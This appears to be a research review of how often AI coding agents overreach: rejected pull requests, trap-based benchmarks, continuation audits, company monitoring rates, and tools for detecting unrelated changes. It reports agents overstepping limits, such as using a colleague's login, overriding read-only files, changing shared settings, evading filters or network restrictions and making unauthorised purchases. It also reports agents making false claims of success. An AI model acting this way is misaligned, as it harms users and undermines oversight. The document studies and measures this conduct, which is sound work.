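Reviewers rarely reject an agent's pull request explicitly for doing too much, but very often they give no reason at all. Four studies read the discussions of rejected agent pull requests:

- Watanabe and colleagues read all 92 rejections in their Claude Code sample.
- Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 109 for each of five agents, plus 109 by humans.
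- Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 across the same five agents.
- Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 bug fixes by four agents.

In the table, "too much or unwanted" combines rejections for size, needless complexity, lack of value and lack of interest to the project.

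| Study | Rejected agent pull requests | Too much or unwanted | No stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 6 (6.5%), including 3 for size | 59 (64%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 19 (3.5%), including 8 for size | 376 (69%) |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600, of which 38 were no longer accessible | 24 (4%) | 228 (38%) closed without human review |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | No such category | 151 (49%) |

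Only Nakashima and colleagues compare agents with humans, and the two rates are close. By the same count, 3 of the 109 rejected human pull requests (2.8%) were unwanted, and 62% were rejected without a stated reason.

They emphasise that reviewers rejected only agents' pull requests for size, at 1.5% compared with 0% for humans. But there were only eight such rejections, and if they were spread at random over all 654 pull requests, there would be a 23% chance that none was of a human's pull request. Seven of the eight were of Claude Code's pull requests, which were also larger in the Python comparison, so the problem may be real for that tool.

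These percentages are all shares of *rejected* pull requests. Complaints about size are much rarer as a share of all pull requests submitted. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, the three rejections for size are 0.5% of the 567 pull requests made with Claude Code.

The categories are also too coarse to reveal much about overreach. None of the four studies has a separate category for unrelated changes. The closest is Ehsani and colleagues' "unwanted features", which includes excessive or unnecessary changes, but one of their examples is a pull request that newer work had replaced. Ehsani and Nakashima also recorded only the main reason for each rejection. If an agent's pull request failed the tests and also rewrote an unrelated file, they could have counted only the test failure.

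Reviewers can also have the extra edits removed and then accept the pull request, so a study of rejections doesn't include these cases. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe one from the project *instructor*. Devin changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone, and the maintainer told it, "Don't edit this file at all". Devin's next attempt left some of the edits in place, so the maintainer asked again. The pull request counts as a success because it was merged, but only after those edits were gone.

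### Why the field comparison isn't like for like

The biggest problem with this comparison is that developers choose which jobs to give an agent. One of the Claude Code pull requests raised a project's test coverage from 70% to 94%, which was presumably the purpose of the task. Developers also seem to have kept more of the housekeeping for themselves, such as version updates, which usually have a single purpose. Watanabe and colleagues matched pull requests by author and project, which removes differences between developers but not between jobs.

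The prompt that led to a pull request is also usually missing from GitHub. If the developer in the timeout example had told the agent to reformat the file too, the reformatting would be part of the request, but the pull request would look the same. These studies therefore can't separate requested changes from unrequested ones. A company that runs its own agents can do so if it keeps the prompts.

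An "agent" pull request can contain a lot of human work. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that developers open Claude Code and Codex pull requests, and most Cursor ones, under their own accounts. They can edit the code before submitting it and add to it afterwards. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, 214 of the 475 merged agent pull requests received more commits before they were merged, and Claude was a named co-author of only 34% of those commits. The later commits added a feature in 33 of the 214. People could therefore have added some of the extra purposes in the 39.9%.

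Pull requests counted as human can also include an agent's work, because these studies generally count a pull request as human when the researchers found no sign of an agent, and developers can use one without saying so. Undisclosed use would make the two groups look more alike than they are. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, 9.0% of the human pull requests from the same weeks as the agents' had a test label, twice the rate in the full human sample. Undisclosed AI help could explain the difference, but the numbers are small enough that it could also be chance.

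The agents in these studies are also out of date. Watanabe and colleagues studied a tool that had just come out, and some developers were only experimenting with it (one pull request includes the remark "I wanted to try Claude Code"). The AIDev comparisons of scope stop in 2025. Farrag's data run to September 2026, but they cover what reviewers mention in their comments, not how much the agents changed. A team that wants to know whether a current agent combines more work in a pull request than the team's own developers do will have to measure it.

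## How often do agents take actions nobody asked for, and is there a human rate to compare?

How often agents take actions nobody asked for depends mostly on the situation. In tests designed to elicit such actions, agents overstep in under 1% to more than 90% of runs, while two AI companies put serious cases at well under 1% of their internal use. None of these sources measured human developers, so they provide no human rate for setting an alarm on such actions.

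The edits in the last few sections all end up in a diff, but actions such as deleting a file, changing a live setting or using a password often don't. Suppose the developer in the timeout example had raised the shared default on the company's settings page instead of in a file. Every other team's service would still wait longer, but the pull request would show only the fix.

### Traps in a test folder

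Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios with a generator called OverEager-Gen and used them for about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. Each scenario has an ordinary request, an isolated folder of files, and a list of traps, which are automatic checks for particular actions outside the request. In the tidy-up example, one trap goes off if the agent deletes the only copy of the passwords. A run counts as overeager if it sets off at least one trap.

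To check that each scenario could distinguish careful agents from careless ones, Qu and colleagues wrote scripts that imitated a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They kept a scenario only if each script set off every trap that the more cautious scripts did, and the overeager script set off at least one more trap than the cautious one.

They tested three of the models in all four products:

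| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. But switching products changed the result for unneeded code by less than two points. That makes some sense, since the model writes the code but the product largely determines when the agent has to ask permission.

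The scenarios about changing configuration are the closest to the shared default in the timeout example. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Code overstepped in 45% of runs of these scenarios, Gemini CLI in 42%, Codex CLI in 20% and OpenHands in none, although there were only 20 such scenarios.

The rates are probably somewhat too high. Two people rechecked 50 runs and rejected six of the 25 that the traps had flagged, a precision of 76%. All six came from one type of scenario with a faulty trap, and that type produced about 18% of Claude Code's hits in the repeat. Qu and colleagues also switched off the permission gate, an automatic check that can block risky commands, so people who leave it on may see fewer such actions.

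### What happens when the request states its limits

In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions. The versions were identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had authorised. Removing that block raised Claude Code's rate considerably with all three models:

| Model running in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
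| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A test that states the limits mainly measures whether the agent can follow a list of them, and real users rarely provide such a list. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 would have looked perfectly safe if judged only on the version with stated limits. An overreach rate therefore means little without knowing how much the request said about scope.

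The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the 500-scenario benchmark, where the wording, files and other features also varied, GLM-4.6's rate was only 2.6 points lower with explicit limits than with none, a gap that chance could easily explain. Results on the 76 scenarios also varied between runs. Without stated limits, MiniMax's rate was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another. Qu and colleagues regard the larger benchmark as the better guide to average rates, and I agree.

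OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar results from an experiment in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated security challenges. When the brief did not mention whether internet access was allowed, the model went after targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the brief ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

OpenAI also tested its models on office tasks full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. A written policy on when to ask for approval lowered that rate to 8.0%. The policy lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

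### Why "one in five" is not an everyday rate

The same seven researchers later built a system to find more of this behaviour, described in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They ran four agent products with five models each, 500 times per pairing, and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

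It would be easy to read this as "agents overstep on one task in five". But SNARE looks for situations in which an agent is likely to overstep. It sorts scenarios into 120 groups by the type of trap and by how the request expresses permission, and keeps a running estimate of how often the agent oversteps in each group. After *s* overeager runs and *f* acceptable ones, the average of that estimate is:

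(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A group with three overeager runs out of four has an estimate of 4/6, or 67%, while a group with none out of four has an estimate of 1/6, or 17%. In each round, the program draws a random value around each estimate and picks the ten groups with the highest values, so the first group will usually get more runs. Each type of trap gets between 15 and 30 of the 500 runs, which keeps any one type from using up most of them. The program also adds one or two nudges towards overstepping to each scenario, in the text or the files.

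Qu and colleagues describe their result as an "elicitation rate, not prevalence", but the choice of scenarios may not have raised it much. The hit rate was slightly lower in the second half of the runs than in the first, when it should have risen if the program was getting better at finding weak spots. The nudges and a broader definition of "overeager" may have raised it more.

The broader definition also includes runs where the agent adds or deletes any file the scenario did not call for, even if the user would have been happy with the change. A new test file like the one in the timeout example could count.

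OpenHands's results show how much such choices can matter. It had the lowest rates in the first benchmark and by far the highest average in SNARE, at 36%. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in the first benchmark and 42.8% in SNARE. Extra files could explain much of that difference, but the scenarios also differed, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a product. In both studies, the product mattered more than the AI model. In SNARE, the product explained 56% of the variation that the statistical model accounted for, compared with 21% for the AI model and 23% for particular combinations of the two.

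### Audits that continue real sessions

Lim and Neo (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 recorded Claude Code sessions from public projects and cut each one off partway. One AI model then simulated the user and the computer, while another continued as the agent. The first model steered each continuation towards one of three situations. They tested three models as the agent, for a total of 900 audits.

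| Situation | What counted | Rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login details are within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changing any file | 6% to 31% |
| The file that needs editing is read-only | Trying to get the edit in anyway | 87% to 94% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest rate for the colleague's login, Kimi K3 for the questions, and GPT-5.6 Terra for the read-only file.

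Lim and Neo also had an AI judge give each audit two scores from 1 to 10. *Deviation* is how far the agent went beyond its "effective mandate", which they define almost exactly as the first section defined "mandate". The judge infers this mandate from the literal request, any explicit limits, any permissive remarks such as "clean it up while you're in there", and earlier approvals in the session. The deviation score also depends on whether the agent asked first or told the user afterwards. *Consequence* depends on how easily someone could undo the unauthorised actions and whether those actions affected shared systems.

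Scoring deviation and consequence separately would help with the timeout patch. The 140 reformatted lines might get a moderate score for deviation but a low one for consequence, because anyone can revert them. The one-line change to the shared default would score much higher for consequence.

About seven in ten audits got the lowest overeagerness score, and the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. But agents did the specific thing the scenario was testing for in roughly 37% of audits. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some audits must have got the lowest score even though the agent did what the scenario was testing for.

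The read-only file probably accounts for most of these. The user had asked for a change to that file, so an agent could reasonably assume the lock was a mistake. Lim and Neo repeated these audits with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13% for Kimi K3. The 87% to 94% range therefore mostly measures what agents do when nobody has told them how to treat read-only files.

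The middle row of the table also depends on a strict rule that counts changes to any file. When a person rechecked ten of the question-only audits, they disagreed with the judge on three, and in all three the agent had changed only comments or documents. Lim and Neo kept those as hits under their rule. If overreach has to go *materially* beyond the mandate, many teams would not count them.

The audits seem about as realistic as the original sessions they were based on. An AI judge compared both with other real sessions, and found the audits more realistic 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time. The figure was 29% for audits invented from scratch. However, in some audits the agents never came across the colleague's login details, so the 1% to 6% partly reflects a lack of opportunity.

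### From a scenario to a working day

A rate of 94% in one situation is compatible with a very low rate in daily use, because the situation may be rare. If each task involves at most one such situation, then:

everyday rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Here *p* is the share of tasks in which a situation comes up, and *r* is how often the agent oversteps when it does. If the agent encounters a read-only file in one task out of 500 and overrides the lock 90% of the time, that situation adds 0.18 percentage points to the everyday rate. Benchmarks and audits estimate *r* for situations the researchers chose, but they don't estimate *p*. Averaging over their scenarios amounts to assuming that all of them are equally common.

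### What records of real use contain

The best public evidence on everyday use comes from developers' complaints. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes where the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and found 16,118. In 10.2% of these episodes, or about eight per 100 sessions, the agent had gone beyond the scope of the request on its own initiative. In one common pattern, the agent took a question as permission to change the code, as in the question-only audits.

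The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38.3% of the episodes (one episode could fall into several categories). Many of these violations are unrelated to overreach, such as when the agent asks for confirmation after the developer has told it not to.

This method lets the developer who made the request decide what was unwanted, but it misses anything they did not notice or quietly undid. The sessions also come from people who chose to make their logs public, and they include unwanted edits as well as other actions.

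Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes that were hard to reverse, or about one per 1,900 sessions. Nine of the 11 affected the state of the project or outside systems, such as a release that the agent finalised without confirmation, so an alarm based only on code changes could easily have missed them. The count is rough because an AI model labelled the severity of episodes, and its labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

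OpenAI used simulation to estimate how often agents overreach when its own staff use them. It took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo that turn with simulated responses from the computer. An automatic monitor then graded the severity of the model's behaviour. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, which is close to a definition of serious overreach. In one case, a user asked for an hourly helper to look after failing code checks, and the model gave it much broader permissions than the job required.

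| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Overreach that a developer objected to | About 8 per 100 sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Damage that was hard to reverse, of any kind | About 0.05 per 100 sessions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Severity 3 flags | 0.135% of simulated tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Severity 3 flags | 0.063% of simulated tasks |

The monitor also flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's at a milder severity of 1 or 2. Those flags include overstated confidence and false claims of success, so the percentages aren't rates of minor unrequested actions.

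The same two models did far worse in tests built to provoke them. In one test, where the agent had just met a warning or an access restriction, Sol tried to find another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at their highest reasoning setting. The test design explains only part of the gap between these rates and the 0.135% and 0.063%, because those cover only serious cases and the ones in this test were mostly low-stakes. Even so, 64% would be a badly wrong estimate of Sol's everyday rate.

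Anthropic monitored real internal use of its models and reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It reports the same upper bound for Claude Mythos 5.1, and adds that this model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. In both cases the model was trying to finish the user's task.

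A completion is one response from the model, and an agent can need many to finish a task. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of such an action, a task with 100 completions would have about a 1% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's limit therefore does not show that its models overstep less often than OpenAI's. Both companies' figures also omit actions their monitors missed, and their own staff may not use agents the way other developers do.

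### No human rate for actions

None of these studies or company reports has a human comparison group. Qu and colleagues tested only agents in both of their studies, and Lim and Neo audited only models. Tang and colleagues counted developers' objections to an agent's work but not to each other's work.

The commit and pull-request studies can't supply the missing human rate, because they cover only what somebody committed. A developer who deletes the wrong folder, borrows a colleague's login or changes a live setting by hand may leave nothing in the project's history. It would be a mistake to treat that lack of records as a human rate of zero, or to apply a rate for edits, such as the 37% of human patches with refactoring, to deleted files.

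Companies may have some of the necessary data in their access logs and command histories. But a log entry showing that someone used a login doesn't show whether they had permission. To count unrequested actions, a researcher would also need the request and any spoken agreement around it, which would be even harder to recover than the prompts missing from public pull requests.

The most direct solution would be to give human developers the same test folders, requests and traps as the agents. This is practical for fairly common actions. If people overstepped in 5% of runs, 500 runs would measure the rate to within about two percentage points. Serious actions would take far more work, because showing with 95% confidence that people's rate is below Astra's 0.063% would require about 4,800 human tasks without an incident. Even then, the measured rate could be too low, because developers who know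 that someone is recording every command would probably be more careful than usual.

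## How well can people and tools recognise an unrelated change?

Tools recognise clear-cut unrelated changes fairly well but debatable ones badly, so the share they flag can be far from the true share. In one study, one method of finding unneeded code flagged 9% of the blocks it checked when about 17% were unneeded, and another flagged 17% when about 12% were. Using a detector to compare agents with humans therefore requires knowing its error rates.

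Human labels aren't fully reliable either. For 14% of the changed production lines, Herbold and colleagues' labellers could not agree on whether the line belonged to the fix, so a tool's result can be right even when it differs from a human label.

### How untangling tools group changes

An alarm could run an untangling tool on a diff and go off when the tool finds more than one group of changes, or when a group seems unrelated to the ticket. These tools differ mainly in the evidence they use to group changes.

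Older tools look for direct links in the code, as ClusterChanges did in the Office changesets. Herzig and Zeller's method combines several clues, such as how far apart the files are, whether one piece of code calls the other, and whether the two have often changed together.

Later tools build a *dependency graph*. Each statement is a point, and an arrow joins two statements if one uses a value that the other sets, or controls whether the other runs. Flexeme combines the graphs from before and after the change and adds information about how names travel through the code. It starts with small groups of changes and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. UTango learns what counts as similar. Its neural network turns each change and the surrounding code into a list of numbers, and UTango groups changes with similar numbers. UTango also looks for near-copies, such as the same replacement made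 in several places.

Graphs miss changes that belong together but don't refer to each other. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the search engine Elasticsearch, where a test creates an index, queries it and deletes it in three separate loops. The edits to these loops belong together, but no statement uses a value from another loop. Hou and colleagues found changes like these in 71% of the commits they sampled from one C# project and 62% of those from another.

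Graphs can also link unrelated changes. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit that corrects a variable's type and fixes a mistyped function name in code that uses the variable. The two fixes are unrelated, but the shared variable links them in the graph.

Both teams therefore use language models to judge what each change is for. Hou and colleagues' tool, ColaUntangle, runs one model that looks for dependencies and another that looks for similar meaning or wording and for cosmetic edits. A third model combines their answers and revises the result for up to three rounds if their answers still conflict. Atomizer uses a model to describe what each change does, how it affects the program and why the developer made it. It then groups changes by purpose, and a reviewing model rejects any group that contains a change that doesn't belong.

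The newer tools would probably handle the shared default in the timeout patch worse than the older ones. The payment code doesn't use that default, so a dependency graph should not connect the two edits. A language model could easily group them, because both raise a timeout. None of these tools could separate the renamed variable from the new limit, because they sort whole statements and both edits are in the same statement.

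### What the accuracy scores count

Researchers usually test untangling tools by merging clean commits and checking whether the tool can recover the originals. One of the two standard collections contains 1,612 merged C# commits, each made from two or three originals. The other contains more than 14,000 merged Java commits, each made from two to 32 originals.

One common score is the share of *changed* statements that the tool puts in the right group. Another is the share of *all* statements, including unchanged ones, that it classifies correctly. Suppose a merged commit covers 200 statements, of which ten changed. Eight of those belong to the payment fix and its test, and the other two raise the shared default and update a check on it.

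| How a tool groups the ten changed statements | Accuracy on changed statements | Accuracy on all statements | Shared default separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 8/10 = 80% | 198/200 = 99% | No |
| The fix in two groups of four, the shared default in a third | 6/10 = 60% | 196/200 = 98% | Yes |

In the second row, only one of the two groups of four can count as the payment fix, so the other four statements are wrong. The tool that missed the shared default completely gets the higher score. Neither score is a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so a team can't use either to judge how an alarm would perform.

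The scores are still useful for comparing tools. Hou and colleagues report these results for changed statements:

| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | – | 17% |
| One group per file | – | 24% |
| ClusterChanges | 7% | 17% |
| Herzig and Zeller's method | 28% | 23% |
| Flexeme | 34% | – |
| UTango | 46% | 34% |
| HD-GNN, a newer graph tool | 50% | 38% |
| Language model with a plain instruction | 60% | 59% |
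| ColaUntangle | 72% | 69% |

On Java, ClusterChanges did no better than leaving all changes in one group. Measuring accuracy over all statements hides most of the differences between tools, because unchanged statements are easy to classify. By that measure, UTango scores 90% on C# and ColaUntangle scores 93%.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the language models' lead, although they could have seen the original commits in training. On 300 merged commits from after the model's release, ColaUntangle scored 70% for C# and 66% for Java, close to its usual results. Zhu and colleagues report 57% for Atomizer on the C# collection, slightly below what Hou and colleagues got from a plain instruction, but the two teams ran their tests separately.

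### Why merged commits flatter the tools

An alarm has to flag tangled commits and stay silent on the rest. The two collections of merged commits test only the first task, because every commit in them is tangled. A tool that split every ordinary bug fix in two would score no lower for those false alarms.

The boundaries between changes are probably also too easy to find. Each original commit was complete on its own, so the collections will rarely contain a case like the timeout patch, where a rename and an unrelated fix share a line. The researchers who built the collections tried to make them realistic by merging commits that were close in time and touched related code.

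Tests on real commits give mixed evidence of how much this matters. Zhu and colleagues used a small set labelled by expert developers. On C#, UTango scored 39%, down from 45% on merged commits, and HD-GNN scored 43%, down from 51%, but Atomizer rose from 57% to 62%. On Java, UTango scored 38% and HD-GNN 49%, both higher than on merged commits (see the table above). Merged Java commits may be unusually hard because they can combine as many as 32 originals, far more than a typical real commit.

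Some answers scored as errors in these tests are correct. Hou and colleagues examined 50 of ColaUntangle's mistakes. In 17 of them, the supposedly clean commit already mixed purposes, so the tool was right to split it. In another 11, the tool had grouped very similar edits from different commits, and it might make the same mistake with the two timeouts.

A split that matches the original commits can still be wrong for an alarm. In a small user study, ColaUntangle separated a bug fix from its new tests and a version update, as the original commits had. One developer gave this split a low rating because they thought a fix and its tests belong together.

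### Splitting agents' patches

Untangling tools split almost every large agent patch into several groups of changes. Jiang and colleagues tried them on 131 patches by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, with a median of seven files and 350 added lines. Of the patches it could process, Atomizer left only 3% whole. Armchr, which also uses a language model, left 7% whole, and RucTangle, Jiang and colleagues' own tool, left 1%. An alarm for "more than one group" would therefore go off for at least 93% of these patches.

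The agents had developed the software over several rounds, and each round could bring new requirements, so the patches naturally did several things and not all of the 93% necessarily contained overreach. The tools also split the patches into different numbers of groups, with medians of five for Armchr, six for Atomizer and eight for RucTangle, so a threshold for one tool can't be reused for another.

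Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the project could still load its tests after each commit in the split history. For Atomizer, Armchr and two simpler methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the histories failed at some step. RucTangle's histories all passed, partly because it merges commits when it can't otherwise fix a failure. An alarm could use the same check. If the program won't run without a supposedly unrelated group of changes, that group may well be part of the task.

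Splitting a patch can still help when the grouping is imperfect. Jiang and colleagues gave RucTangle's histories, and a pointer to the commit that probably caused the fault, to other agents that were repairing faulty patches. The success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron. Two of the six models they tested did not improve.

### Language models as labellers

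An alarm can also ask a language model directly what a change is for. Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025), in *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, tested this on 1,764 changes to individual Java methods. The task was to decide whether each change was part of a bug fix. Their best system used a language model to turn the diff and commit message into numbers, then trained a small classifier on them:

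| Type of change | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a bug fix | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Not part of a bug fix | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. As an alarm for changes that don't belong to the fix, this classifier would have a detection rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 9%.

Real tangled commits would probably be harder to classify. Of the 1,764 changes, 730 came from bug-fixing commits that changed only one method, and 727 came from methods that had never been part of a bug fix. Only 307 came from bug fixes that touched several methods, and 141 of those were unrelated. The classifier made about 170 mistakes. If all the mistakes were among the 307 difficult cases, it would be right on only 45% of those cases.

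The commit message also helps with the easy cases. GPT-4o's F1 for bug fixes was 0.88 with the message and 0.73 without it. But a message about a bug fix is misleading when the change being classified is unrelated to the fix. In one commit to the code checker PMD, the message described a bug fix, but the only change in one of the methods was a renamed variable. Simple prompts led to the rename being labelled as part of the fix, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced the correct label.

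In *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026) asked models to name every purpose in a commit from a list of seven, including features, fixes, refactoring and tests. They measured the *Hamming loss*, the share of the seven yes-or-no answers, one for each purpose, that are wrong. If a commit contains a fix and documentation, and the model answers "fix and tests", two of the seven answers are wrong and the loss is 0.29.

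| Purposes in the commit | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The first row matters most for false alarms because its commits have only one purpose. A loss of 0.04 over seven answers comes to about 0.28 mistakes per commit, so up to 28% of these commits could have at least one wrong label. For GPT-4.1, with a loss of 0.10, the limit is about 70%. The real shares are probably lower, since replacing the right purpose with a wrong one counts as two mistakes. An empty answer would have a loss of 0.14 on these commits, not much worse than GPT-4.1's.

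Koh and colleagues also made their tangled commits by merging clean ones, and they merged the messages too. The message the model read therefore covered every purpose of the commit, whereas real developers often don't mention the extra changes. Without messages, the trained model's loss rose from 0.10 to 0.15. The merged commits always combined different types of work, so the test doesn't show whether a model would notice two unrelated bug fixes in one commit.

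Models did much worse on individual lines from real commits. Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, asked three models to label 212 of the lines that Herbold and colleagues' volunteers had labelled. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 58%, compared with 37% for always giving the most common label, "test". Letting a model search the whole project as an agent didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54% to 56% as an agent and 55% to 58% when it saw only the nearby changes.

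Much of the shortfall comes from 42 lines on which the original labellers had not agreed. The expected answer for these was "unclear", which Sonnet almost never gave. One of its agent versions never gave it and so got all 42 wrong. That version's overall score of 56% corresponds to 70% on the 170 lines with an agreed label.

Härtel also examined 34 of the lines on which at least two of the systems disagreed with the human label. The label was clearly right for only six. For 18, the rules allowed more than one answer, for example when a test checked the bug fix and could count as either "test" or "bug fix". Clearer rules might therefore help as much as a better model. But the sample contains only one refactoring line and no unrelated improvements, so it can't show how well models spot the edits an alarm is meant to catch.

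Refactoring detectors also don't identify the purpose of a change. In Herbold's data, 21.6% of the lines that RefactoringMiner marked were part of the bug fix, so its precision in detecting unrelated changes was at most 78%.

### How well can tools find unneeded code?

Goel and colleagues checked whether their test for unneeded code can find code that a developer probably wouldn't have written. They identified the agent blocks that lay outside every function the developer's patch had touched, which were 2,607 of 14,591. The test flagged 62% of these outside blocks, and 43% of the blocks it flagged were outside, so it must also have flagged about 18% of the other blocks.

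A detector's *AUROC* is the chance that it gives a random outside block a higher score than a random inside one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The test for unneeded code scored 0.718, while block size scored 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. For whole patches, the share of unneeded lines was also more closely correlated with the share of outside code (rank correlation 0.40) than patch size relative to the developer's patch was (0.25).

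Code outside the developer's functions isn't necessarily overreach, because a bug can have more than one good fix. Goel and colleagues plan to have people label 80 blocks as required or over-editing. Two AI models have already labelled the blocks and agreed on 72, but that doesn't show that human reviewers would agree with them.

Their test also relies on the benchmark's tests, which a team won't have for a new ticket. The two clean-up methods from the first section, self-audit and pruning, don't need those tests. In self-audit, the model justifies its own patch piece by piece. Pruning relies on the agent's tests and the project's existing ones.

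| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks checked | 13,729 | 5,060 |
| Blocks flagged | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Detection rate (recall) | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| False alarm rate, implied by the rows above | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Blocks truly unneeded, implied by the rows above | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| Patches that still solved the task afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The two methods cover different sets of patches, because pruning works only when the agent's tests can run on their own. Whether a change counts as "truly unneeded" here depends on the stricter check from the earlier comparison, which uses the developer's patch as its reference.

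Self-audit misses most unneeded code, but it is selective. Among the blocks that could be removed without failing the task's tests, models dropped 40.5% of those whose extra behaviour was missing from the developer's patch, but only 14.7% of those whose behaviour the patch shared. Pruning's mistakes mostly affect useful behaviour that no available test covers. Either method could produce warnings for a reviewer, but automatic deletion would be risky, especially with pruning, which broke about one patch in nine.

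None of these detectors checks whether a change was authorised, so all of them could approve the higher shared default if it looked relevant to the ticket. Detectors for unauthorised actions also make mistakes. The traps in Qu and colleagues' scenarios had a precision of 76% when people rechecked them. Precision depends on how common overreach is in the test, so that figure can't be applied to everyday use.

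### Correcting a rate for detector error

A team that knows how often its detector makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true rate of unrelated changes from the rate the detector reports. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the detection rate and the *specificity*, which is the share of acceptable changes that the detector doesn't flag (1 minus the false alarm rate).

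The observed rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

observed = true × detection rate + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of human diffs and 20% of agent diffs, and catches 80% of unrelated changes in both. Its specificity is 0.95 on human diffs but 0.90 on agent diffs. Correcting for these error rates gives a true human rate of (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 20% and a true agent rate of 0.10/0.70, or about 14%.

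| Out of 1,000 diffs | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Diffs with an unrelated change | 200 | 143 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 114 |
| Diffs without one | 800 | 857 |
| Flagged by mistake | 40 | 86 |
| Total flagged | 200 | 200 |

The detector makes the two groups look identical, although agents make unrelated changes less often. If the specificities were swapped, agents would look no worse than humans even when they were worse.

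Differences like this are plausible because agents tend to write more tests and longer descriptions than developers, and either could change how often a detector goes wrong. In Goel and colleagues' study, the stricter check overturned 84% of the "unneeded" verdicts on developers' code but only 35% of those on agents' code. That check favours developers, so the real gap could be much smaller. Still, a detector tested on human commits may not work equally well on an agent's.

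The team therefore has to label a random sample of diffs from each group by hand, including diffs the detector did not flag. Small samples leave much uncertainty. If the 0.90 for agents came from 100 acceptable diffs, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.83 to 0.94, and the true agent rate could be from about 5% to 19%. With 1,000 acceptable diffs, the range would shrink to about 12% to 16%, ignoring uncertainty in the other two numbers.

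The formula also fails when the detector is barely better than guessing, because its denominator is close to zero and small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. The rate can also come out negative. If the detector flagged 8% of agent diffs with a specificity of 0.90, the formula would give −3%, which probably means that the specificity is wrong for those diffs or that the sample was too small.

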